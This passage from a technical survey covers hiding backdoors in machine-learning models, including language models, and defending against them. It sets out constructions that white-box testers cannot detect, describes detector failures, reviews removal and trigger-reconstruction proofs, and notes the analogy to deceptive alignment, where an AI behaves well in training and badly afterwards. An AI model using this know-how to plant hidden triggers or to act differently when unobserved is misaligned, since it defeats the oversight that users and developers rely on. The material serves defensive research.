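Hiding a backdoor from a tester with white-box access is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues managed it only for simple models. Their main example uses random Fourier features, a method that passes an input through many random cosine waves and then learns how to weight them:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

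Training sets only the weights $w_i$. The vectors $g_i$ come from a Gaussian distribution and stay fixed. The attacker trains the model on the customer's data as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the $g_i$. The tampered vectors look Gaussian, but along one secret direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Because of this spacing, adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of every term in the sum and so changes the classification.

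To detect the backdoor, a tester must distinguish the layered vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones without knowing the direction. Cryptographers had already shown that an efficient way to do this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The encryption now replacing schemes that quantum computers could break relies on the same problem being hard. Under a different assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron.

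Proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not protect the customer here, because the supplier did run it. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers or help generate them.

Undetectable backdoors also make it harder to test whether models resist adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust models. An undetectable backdoor for that method would give a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust ones. It would then be impossible in general to certify that a finished model is robust.

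The random-feature backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Its key is a fixed offset, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to recover the key and use it. More seriously, the key may offer no advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in this model than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still holds, but Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the need for a secret key as a difference between backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples, and that difference disappears in this construction.

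### Building the random-feature backdoor

The random-feature construction had no reference implementation for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built one in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), using two standard Python numerical libraries. In their main test, with inputs of 64 numbers and 1,200 random features, the backdoored model was right on 68.8% of clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a model without the backdoor.

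Adding the key changed 86.9% of the predictions, although the theorem guarantees near certainty. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a constant in the proof. This constant depends on how decisively the trained classifier separates its inputs, and nobody can calculate it in advance. A stricter setting raised the figure to 99.9%, but it also made the obvious way of generating the random vectors impractically slow for some model sizes. Collins and colleagues had to derive a faster method, which is not in the original paper.

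A fake key chosen at random changed 49% of the predictions. Collins and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the real key matters, but it also means that an outsider who can query the model would usually need only a few random offsets to change a given result. This fits the observation that the key gives its owner little advantage.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests and found no significant difference between backdoored and honest models. This is weak evidence of undetectability. They also found no significant difference between two honest models, but that shows only that the tests rarely raise false alarms, not that they would catch a real difference. No tester tried to exploit knowledge of the construction. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the sizes of their models for convenience and did not check them against any known threshold at which the lattice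 assumption becomes meaningful. They add that repeated use of the same offset might be visible in a log of inputs even if the backdoor can't be detected from the model itself. Their work shows that an ordinary programmer can build the mechanism, but whether it is undetectable still depends on the proof.

### Models delivered in scrambled form

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. It did so by redefining an honest supplier as one who trains a model and then obfuscates it, rewriting it as a program that behaves identically but whose workings nobody can follow. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

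The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored model gives different outputs from the honest model on a few inputs, so the guarantee does not apply to that pair directly. The proof therefore uses an intermediate program with a locked branch that no input can open. This program behaves exactly like the honest model, so the guarantee applies to those two. One-way functions then make it infeasible to tell the intermediate program from the backdoored model, whose branch can be opened with a key.

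The attacker controls the finished model, and the tester sees the whole model, but in scrambled form. In this setting the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whereas each construction of Goldwasser and colleagues has only one of these properties. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models. Words have no last digits to alter slightly, so the attacker has to hide the activating signal in ordinary-looking text. The proof assumes that a suitable method of hiding it exists.

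Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this kind of obfuscation is far from practical and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, unlike the networks people actually train. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models, since the theorem does not give an attacker a way to hide the same backdoor in a network delivered in its ordinary form.

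### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) examines the kind of model that people download from public repositories. The attacker takes an honestly trained image classifier, alters weights in its final layers and publishes it. The tester can see every weight and knows the attacker's method.

The difficulty is that nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces, so there is nothing to compare the altered model with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define their own clean reference, which is the original classifier with a measured amount of Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a faint signal along a secret direction. Telling the two apart amounts to a known statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).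 The tester receives samples in $d$ dimensions and must decide between

$$\mathcal N(0, I_d) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal N(0, I_d + \theta\, v v^\top),$$

where $v$ is an unknown direction with only $k$ nonzero coordinates. In the second case the samples vary slightly more along $v$ than along other directions. Trying every set of $k$ coordinates would take far too long, and faster methods are believed to fail when $\theta$ is small enough.

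The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which is to detect whether someone has picked $k$ points in a random network of $n$ points and linked every pair of them. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this when $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$, and an efficient method for sparse PCA would provide one. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one from signatures. The tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but Choudhary and colleagues cannot say how quickly, and known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out meeting the usual cryptographic standard.

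Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, and this choice deserves more scrutiny than the hardness assumption. They argue that the noisy copy is clean because it gives the same labels as the original, so a sound detector has to pass it. They prove this agreement for inputs that the original classifies by a clear margin, and in their tests the two models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. Suppose a repository flags all weights with added noise. This test is unsound by their definition because it also flags harmless models, but in practice it would raise few false alarms if honest suppliers rarely add such noise. The theorem shows only that nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a noisy copy of the original, so it doesn't rule out distinguishing it from the models that honest suppliers normally publish. A user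 who has the original can also see immediately that the weights have changed.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of network and three image datasets, running each combination ten times. Average attack success ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. They summarise the loss of clean accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the losses in their full results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

The backdoored version of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, averaged 85.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, while the noisy reference version averaged 94.3%. A tester could often tell the two apart just by measuring accuracy on clean pictures. The theorem implies that this test must stop working as the layers get wider, but it would still work at the size used in the experiment. The vision transformer, a newer design, lost at most 1.4 points, so measuring its accuracy would be much less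 useful for detecting the backdoor.

They also ran three published detectors, all of which use trigger inversion. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. The overall mean of 0.12 is no better than guessing. Chance alone produces a positive score because each setting had only ten backdoored models and ten references, and a difference in either direction counted as an advantage. A detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would average about 0.16. FeatureRE mostly flagged every model in a setting or none.

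UNICORN did much better in two settings, with an advantage of 0.50 in each. In one, it flagged five of the ten backdoored vision transformers trained on traffic signs and none of the reference models. Ten models of each kind are too few to show whether it works in these settings.

A backdoor that is hard to detect may still be easy to remove. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers on a small set of clean images, attack success on the ResNet trained on house-number images fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, however, attack success stayed above 99% for two of the three networks.

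### Testers with unlimited computing power

All the backdoors described so far are only computationally undetectable, so a tester with enough time could find them. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some deep networks can have statistically undetectable backdoors, which even a tester with unlimited time could not reliably find. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to a much smaller number $m$ and stays fixed during training. Later layers can be trained, but they must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels. The attacker controls only how the first matrix is drawn.

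This backdoor does something different from the others. The key is a vector $z$ that the attacker can add to any input $x$, and the model $M$ then gives almost the same output for both:

$$M(x + z) \approx M(x).$$

The attacker can make the model treat two different inputs as nearly identical, which could mislead a system that matches pictures by comparing the model's outputs. This gives the attacker some control, but much less than the ability to choose a label, such as making the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

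The proof works because honestly trained models have the same weakness. There are $2^n$ vectors with entries $\pm 1$, and a matrix that compresses strongly will send some of them almost to zero. The dishonest trainer draws the matrix and one such vector together, which makes matrices with many such vectors slightly more likely than under honest training. Almost all random matrices have nearly the same number of these vectors, so the distortion is small. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$.

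This part of the proof requires no hardness assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues need the lattice assumption only to show that an efficient outsider cannot find pairs as close as the attacker's. The attacker's advantage over such an outsider grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. Anyone with unlimited computing time could find such pairs by exhaustive search, including in honest models. The attacker has hardly changed the model and mainly knows something about it that others cannot work out.

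A tester can still have a nonzero advantage in detecting a "statistically undetectable" backdoor. The weights of a backdoored matrix are very slightly too small on average, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a tester can exploit this efficiently by adding up the squares of the weights. The advantage depends on how much the layer compresses its input. In their demonstration, the first layer reduces pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Applying their calculation to those dimensions gives the test an advantage of about 0.16. An advantage below 0.01 would require compressing the input about 800 to one, which would reduce a 784-pixel picture to a single number. The theorem is therefore more relevant to models with very large inputs and severe compression. Bogdanov and colleagues leave an exact estimate for practical sizes to future work.

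Another of their experiments suggests that the key can be extremely powerful. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted vector produced an output 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best that three other search methods found. But the theorem does not cover a key this strong, because the backdoored matrices then differ measurably from honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that only inefficient tests could exploit the difference, but they have not proved it. They also suggest that a developer could put the key to benign use, as proof of having trained the model.

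### What the proofs assume

| Result | Models covered | What the tester has | What undetectability rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One layer of random cosine features | All weights | Lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer with random weights | All weights | Planted clique, through sparse PCA |
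| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, obfuscated before release | The full scrambled program | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | Planted clique, through sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing time | No hardness assumption |

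Some of these assumptions are safer than others. If one-way functions did not exist, digital signatures and most other cryptography would fail. Researchers have scrutinized lattice problems for years because the new encryption standards depend on them. Planted clique is a respectable conjecture about random networks, but no widely used encryption relies on it, so fewer people have had a reason to try to disprove it.

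Breaking one of these assumptions would affect some proofs more than others. The black-box result needs only one secure signature scheme, so if one scheme were broken, an attacker could switch to another. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would invalidate the guarantee for random features. It would also invalidate the proof that outsiders cannot match the attacker in the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues. Those backdoored networks would still be just as hard to tell from honest ones.

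## Proofs that backdoors can be removed or reconstructed

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In the paper's example, a tax office buys a fraud-screening model from an outside company. The company could sell taxpayers small changes that get a fraudulent return accepted, such as a different way of writing an address, or build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The tax office wants predictions that are free of these backdoors even if it can't detect them.

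### A program that corrects itself

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$C(x,+,y) = P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr).$$

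The $u$ cancels out. For example, if $n = 1{,}000$, $x = 370$, $y = 850$ and $u = 580$, the program computes $370 + 580 = 950$ and $850 - 580 = 270$. These add up to 1,220, which is 220 modulo 1,000. That is the right answer for $370 + 850$, and the user gets it without asking for that sum directly.

All three calls are correct with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%. If the user repeats the calculation with 101 random values of $u$ and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong about 1% of the time, even for a sum that $P$ always gets wrong.

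This example depends on the errors being scattered, but an attacker would place them deliberately. An attacker could make the first call fail for every $u$ by corrupting every sum that starts with 370, which is only one sum in a thousand. A defence against chosen errors therefore needs each query to look like an ordinary random input, whichever input the attacker is targeting. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues devote much of their technical work to finding such queries for prediction models.

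### What counts as removal

They define a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among the models that are accurate enough on average. A mitigator is a procedure that queries the suspect model and may also draw fresh, honestly labelled data. It is secure if its output is practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker chose.

To state this precisely, let $\mathcal G$ be the distribution of the mitigator's output. Let $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$ be a distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspect model, such as the models an honest training run would produce. The strongest version of the definition requires that

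$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal G,\ \mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}) \le \mathrm{negl}(s)$$

for every sufficiently accurate suspect model. TV is the total variation distance, and the right-hand side shrinks extremely fast as the defender raises the security setting $s$. The cleaned model can still make mistakes, but the attacker has no influence over which ones.

The guarantee requires that the suspect model be accurate and that the true labels have a known mathematical structure. The defender can check accuracy on a modest number of labelled samples, but usually has to assume the structure. The guarantee does not depend on anything else about the model, including how the attacker built it.

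Removal must also require fewer resources than training a new model, because a defender with enough clean data could discard the suspect model and train a replacement. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local one cleans one prediction at a time, which can require far fewer resources.

### Structures that allow removal

The global method applies when inputs are lists of $n$ yes-or-no answers, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a subset of the answers. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight in its sum has absolute value at least $\tau$. Shallow decision trees are one example.

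Suppose the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function and the suspect model has a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$. The model's Fourier weights are then within $\tau/3$ of the heavy function's, so a parity that belongs in the function has a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and any other parity has at most $\tau/3$. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds the heavy parities by querying the model. The mitigator then estimates their weights from clean samples instead of the model. The attacker could influence the result only through the list of parities, and that list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model.

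For decision trees of depth at most $\log n$, this takes polynomial time. The standard method for learning such functions from random samples takes time of order $n^{\log n}$, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

The theorem requires the suspect model to be very accurate. With yes-or-no labels, the model may be wrong on at most a share $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. Since $\tau$ cannot exceed 1, the theorem never covers a model that is wrong more than 0.7% of the time. This excludes the tax model in the opening example, which is wrong 10% of the time. For a decision tree seven levels deep, the limit is about one error in 590,000 inputs. This method seems to need some limit of this kind, because a less accurate model could leave out one of the parities entirely, and querying the model would never reveal the omission.

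The local methods are for models that predict a number, such as a price, from $n$ other numbers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region and that the true function is nearly linear. To clean the prediction for an input $x^*$, the mitigator draws a random point $x$ and then a second point $x'$ on the line from $x^*$ through $x$. Because the true function is nearly linear, its values at $x$ and $x'$ approximately determine its value at $x^*$. The mitigator repeats this and takes the median of the estimates, which removes the effect of an occasional corrupted answer.

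In a ball of high dimension $n$, only a share $2^{-n}$ of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. If $x^*$ is the centre and the mitigator picks $x'$ evenly along the radius, half of its choices fall in this tiny inner region, which an attacker could corrupt entirely with no measurable loss of accuracy. The mitigator therefore uses a different distribution along the line, chosen so that $x'$ taken on its own is as evenly spread as any ordinary input.

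This method needs no clean data, and its number of queries does not grow with $n$, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of samples at least proportional to $n$. However, the method loses a lot of precision. To guarantee a prediction to within $\delta$, the mitigator needs a suspect model that is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. If a model estimates house prices from 100 numbers, guaranteeing a prediction to within \$20,000 requires the suspect model to be accurate to within \$10 for most houses. The two sampled points tend to be close together and far from $x^*$, so a small error at either one causes a large error in the extrapolated value.

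Within that \$20,000 margin, the attacker fully controls the prediction. A second version prevents the attacker from pushing predictions consistently up or down, if the noise in the true labels is harmless. It estimates the attacker's bias from clean samples and subtracts it. The errors then grow in proportion to $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, but the attacker can still affect how much the predictions vary.

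The same method works for polynomials of degree $d$, using $d+1$ points on the line, but the errors grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$. For $n = 100$ inputs and $d = 2$, this factor is about 160,000 before constants, so the method is practical only for models that are almost exact.

No method of this kind can work for every sort of data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman, which shows that without assumptions about the data distribution, a learner who can query the correct labels at chosen points does essentially no better than one who sees random examples. A universal mitigator would therefore be no faster than training from scratch. Photographs and text are certainly not spread evenly over a convex region, and it remains open whether they have any other structure that a mitigator could use. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence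 preliminary and suggest looking for broader kinds of structure, or using the model's weights as well as its outputs.

### Why smoothing a finished model fails

A simpler idea is to apply randomized smoothing to the finished model, averaging its answers over many noisy copies of each input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed this as a partial remedy in the 2022 paper where they proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Whatever the attacker did to the model, a trigger that changes the input by much less than the size of the noise can have little effect, because the averaged model gives nearly the same output for inputs that close together. If the true function is smooth, the averaging also reduces accuracy only slightly. However, they warned that an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

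The later work by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues identifies a more basic weakness in smoothing, which gives the right answer for $x^*$ only if the model is right on most inputs near $x^*$. That is a reasonable assumption for an honestly trained model, but a dishonest trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood. The model then gives the attacker's answer on every noisy copy of $x^*$, so averaging gives the attacker's answer too. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes because the neighbourhood is such a small part of the input space.

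In the tax example, smoothing might stop the small address changes being sold from working, but it would leave the secret list of favoured people intact. If every return resembling a favoured person's return passes, adding noise to that person's return makes no difference. The 2022 theorem still holds because the smoothed model gives similar returns the same result, although here that result is wrong.

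The mitigators avoid this problem by spreading their queries over the whole input distribution. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), an attacker would have to damage the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can measure, to make such a defence fail at even one chosen point.

Retraining a finished model isn't generally guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs but stays unchanged under gradient descent, the standard training method. A customer might well notice that retraining had no effect, so attackers may be unlikely to use this conversion, but the proof is still a reason not to rely on retraining.

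### A game with a random trigger

The mitigators work only for data with a simple structure. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead ask what kinds of model a defender can protect, and they let the attacker choose the data. Their defender examines one input at a time while the model is in use and decides whether that input is the trigger. They describe this as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

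1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which. The defender sees the function's full description and can also draw random inputs.

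If attackers could choose the trigger, they would always win. They could take two functions that differ on a few inputs, call one the original and the other the backdoored version, and use one of those inputs as the trigger. Nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the original, because the labels could be swapped.

The attacker must also choose $f$ before seeing the trigger $x^*$. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input, its password, and 0 on every other input. An attacker who saw $x^*$ in advance could make it the password of $f$ and give $f^*$ a different random password. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with a random password and a random input that was almost certainly not the password.

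With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of answers. It also determines how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

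where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

In the winning strategy, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new model on them, and repeats this with fresh inputs. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect function on the input in question, the defender flags that input. Each training set must be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a set of about 200,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing none. With $d = 1{,}000$, the proof then limits the defender's failure rate to about 1.5%.

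The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plain-language account of its own work, that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the same calculation would require that the attacker alter at most one input in a billion. ARC adds that these bounds are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks, and that a learning-based defence would benefit wherever learning does better than the theory predicts.

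The general strategy takes exponential time. When the defender must work in polynomial time, any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, by the same method. However, some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct an example, which they call somewhat contrived, from random-looking functions that nobody can learn efficiently. The class needs almost no defence because any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no valid $f^*$.

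Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. Evaluating a tree means following yes-or-no questions down to a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so a random input to a tree with 1,000 leaves ends up deeper than 20 questions less than 0.1% of the time. An attacker who may change the tree's answer on fewer than one in a trillion inputs has to put the trigger in a very deep leaf. The defender flags any input that ends up deeper than 20 questions, which takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

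If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent essentially anything a neural network can. The attacker starts with a scrambled program that produces random-looking answers, changes its answer on the trigger alone, and scrambles it again. A polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when shown the trigger. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether defence is possible for circuits with few layers, which are believed to be hard to learn.

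The model's weakest assumption is that the trigger is random. A real attacker would normally choose a convenient trigger, such as a yellow sticker or a phrase. The assumption fits better when the attacker doesn't choose the input, for example if a customer asks the tax-software company to get one particular return accepted. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on related defences, notes that defence is harder than in its own model if the attacker can choose the distribution, and easier if the attacker can't choose the trigger.

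Christiano and colleagues were also interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would behave well during training and badly once it found signs that training was over. ARC doubts that relearning the function would help against deceptive alignment, because those signs would not be random and the new model might develop the same problem. It is more hopeful about methods that examine how a model reaches an answer, as the depth check does for trees.

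### Trigger rules learned from labels

Many attackers cannot specify a model directly and can only contribute training data. Masahiro Kaneko shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that this limits how well they can hide a trigger rule. Write $V(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ contains the trigger and $V(x) = 0$ if not. Kaneko considers attacks in which information about $V$ reaches the model only through the labels of the training data, as in a dirty-label attack. The proof is short:

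1. The attacker labels $m$ inputs according to $V$ and runs a training procedure on this sample $S$.
2. If the attack succeeds, the trained model fires on all but a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others.
3. Anyone can therefore use the model to predict $V$ by giving it an input and checking whether the backdoor fires. Calling this prediction $h_S(x)$,

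$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].$$

4. The training procedure used nothing about $V$ except the $m$ labels. A defender with $m$ labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get a predictor that is just as good.

If the model misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, and half the inputs contain the trigger, the defender's copy is wrong 3% of the time. The copy has the same two error rates as the model, so it cannot score well just by never raising an alarm.

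It follows that if an efficient learner can pick up a rule from labels, a defender can learn that rule too. A secret key does not help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read the key if it is in the prompt, and otherwise the key can affect the model only through the labels.

The reconstructed rule is a trained model that can flag triggered inputs. It may not give the defender a readable description of the trigger, and it does not remove the backdoor.

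### Experiments with easy and hard rules

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, using language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the learnable rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it fired if the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, had a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Under each rule, half of all possible lists are triggers. The attacker trained the model to reply to triggers with a fixed sentence, and the defender trained another copy of the same starting model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger.

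With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's accuracy on the learnable rule was 0.86 to 0.94 and the defender's was 0.85 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. With 100 triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 0.53 to 0.62 and the defender's was 0.51 to 0.59. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 0.5 however much data they had. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on those, but this did not help with new lists.

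With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is too small for its cryptographic hardness to apply, but it does defeat ordinary gradient-based training, which both sides used. The experiment therefore supports the link between installing and reconstructing a rule, but the claim about every efficient attacker still depends on the proof.

A second experiment used rules more like published text triggers. The backdoor fired only if a prompt contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to get below 5% error, testing a series of sample sizes, each about three times the last. When the defender had correct labels, the two sides needed the same sample size or sizes one step apart.

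Kaneko then removed the correct labels and used PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method, to find likely triggers in the attacker's model. The defender labelled each proposed input by whether the model gave the attacker's reply. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings, and took about one step more data for three to eight. Some of the five runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten, even with 10,000 examples. The search looked for inputs that produced the attacker's exact reply, which a real defender may not know, and it would be harder without that knowledge.

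Three published attacks gave similar results with correct labels. The attacker and defender scored 0.86 and 0.84 for a trigger based on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for one based on writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for one based on word statistics.

### Where the trigger examples come from

One objection is that the theorem requires thousands of inputs correctly marked as triggers, which defenders lack. Anyone with that many examples already knows that the model has a backdoor and has seen it work many times. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a defender would have to collect about a billion prompts to find a thousand examples. After a known attack, investigators might have only a handful of examples, all of the same kind. A defender with the poisoned training set has the examples but must first identify them.

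Kaneko accepts that full access to a model does not by itself supply representative triggers, and that an attacker can deliberately make them rare. Deliberately provoking the model or investigating an incident might supply some. The theorem addresses only whether reconstruction would still be infeasible once these examples were available. Their absence is a decisive objection for anyone trying to find an unknown trigger in a downloaded model. In that case, the PICCOLO results are more informative than the theorem. They suggest that defenders can obtain examples for simple triggers but not for complicated ones. Kaneko considers removal without detection the natural alternative when nobody can get the examples.

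### How these results fit with undetectable backdoors

| | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues | Kaneko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's aim | Remove the backdoor | Recognise the trigger when it arrives | Reconstruct the trigger rule |
| Attacker controls | The whole model and the input under attack | The input distribution and both versions of the model | The rule, the input distribution and the training labels |
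| Defender has | Outputs of the model, sometimes clean data | The whole model and the input in question | The whole model and labelled examples of triggers |
| Main assumption | True labels have a known structure | The trigger is random and few inputs change | The rule reaches the model only through labels |

None of these results contradicts the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. Those proofs are about distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean one. Removal does not require this, because the mitigator applies the same procedure to both.

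A tester who can remove a backdoor may still be unable to tell whether the model had one. The tester could clean the model and compare the two versions, but a disagreement would not prove there was a backdoor. A model without one can also disagree with its cleaned version on some inputs, because both make mistakes. If the backdoor is signature-based, a tester without the key cannot find the inputs that trigger it. The difference may show up only when somebody submits a triggered input, and by then the cleaned version is already giving an answer the attacker did not choose.

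Christiano and colleagues' defender is given the triggered input, which makes the task easier than testing a model in advance. Their result for circuits shows that this is still not enough when the model's workings can be hidden. The mitigators can handle a scrambled model because they use only its outputs, but they need the true labels to have a simple structure. In the circuit construction, the true labels look random, so a mitigator has no pattern to use.

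Kaneko's theorem does not apply to the undetectable backdoors, because their designers put them directly into the model or into the random numbers used for training, not into labels. An attacker who can only mislabel data cannot teach a model to check unforgeable signatures, since the training procedure would have to learn the checking rule from examples, which is infeasible.

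## Experiments with real objects as triggers

An attacker who wears sunglasses as a trigger has much less control over how the trigger looks than one who edits a picture file and can set every pixel. The glasses look smaller from further away and tilt when the wearer turns, hair or a shadow can cover part of them, and the camera may blur or compress the picture before the model receives it. A stranger in a similar pair might also set off the backdoor by accident. However, the attacker only has to walk up to the camera and does not need to break into the system that handles the pictures.

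Abbasi and colleagues conclude that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The supporting experiments cover face recognition, object detection and driving, and some are much more convincing than others.

### Ten faces and seven objects

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors. They collected 3,205 pictures, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven trigger objects. For each attack, they labelled pictures showing one object as a single target person, then mixed about 143 of these poisoned pictures with about 428 clean ones, so that 25% of the training set was poisoned. They then retrained the last layers of a network that already recognised faces, and repeated the attack with each of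 the ten people as the target.

The table gives the attack success rate on three types of network. The last two columns give the share of backdoored models in which Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, found a backdoor, and the share of triggered pictures that STRIP detected.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 34% |
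| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 10% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0% | 39% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | not tested | not tested |

Some of these attacks would have been easy to notice because they lowered clean accuracy. On DenseNet and ResNet50, the dots and tattoos reduced it from almost 100% to between 90% and 93%.

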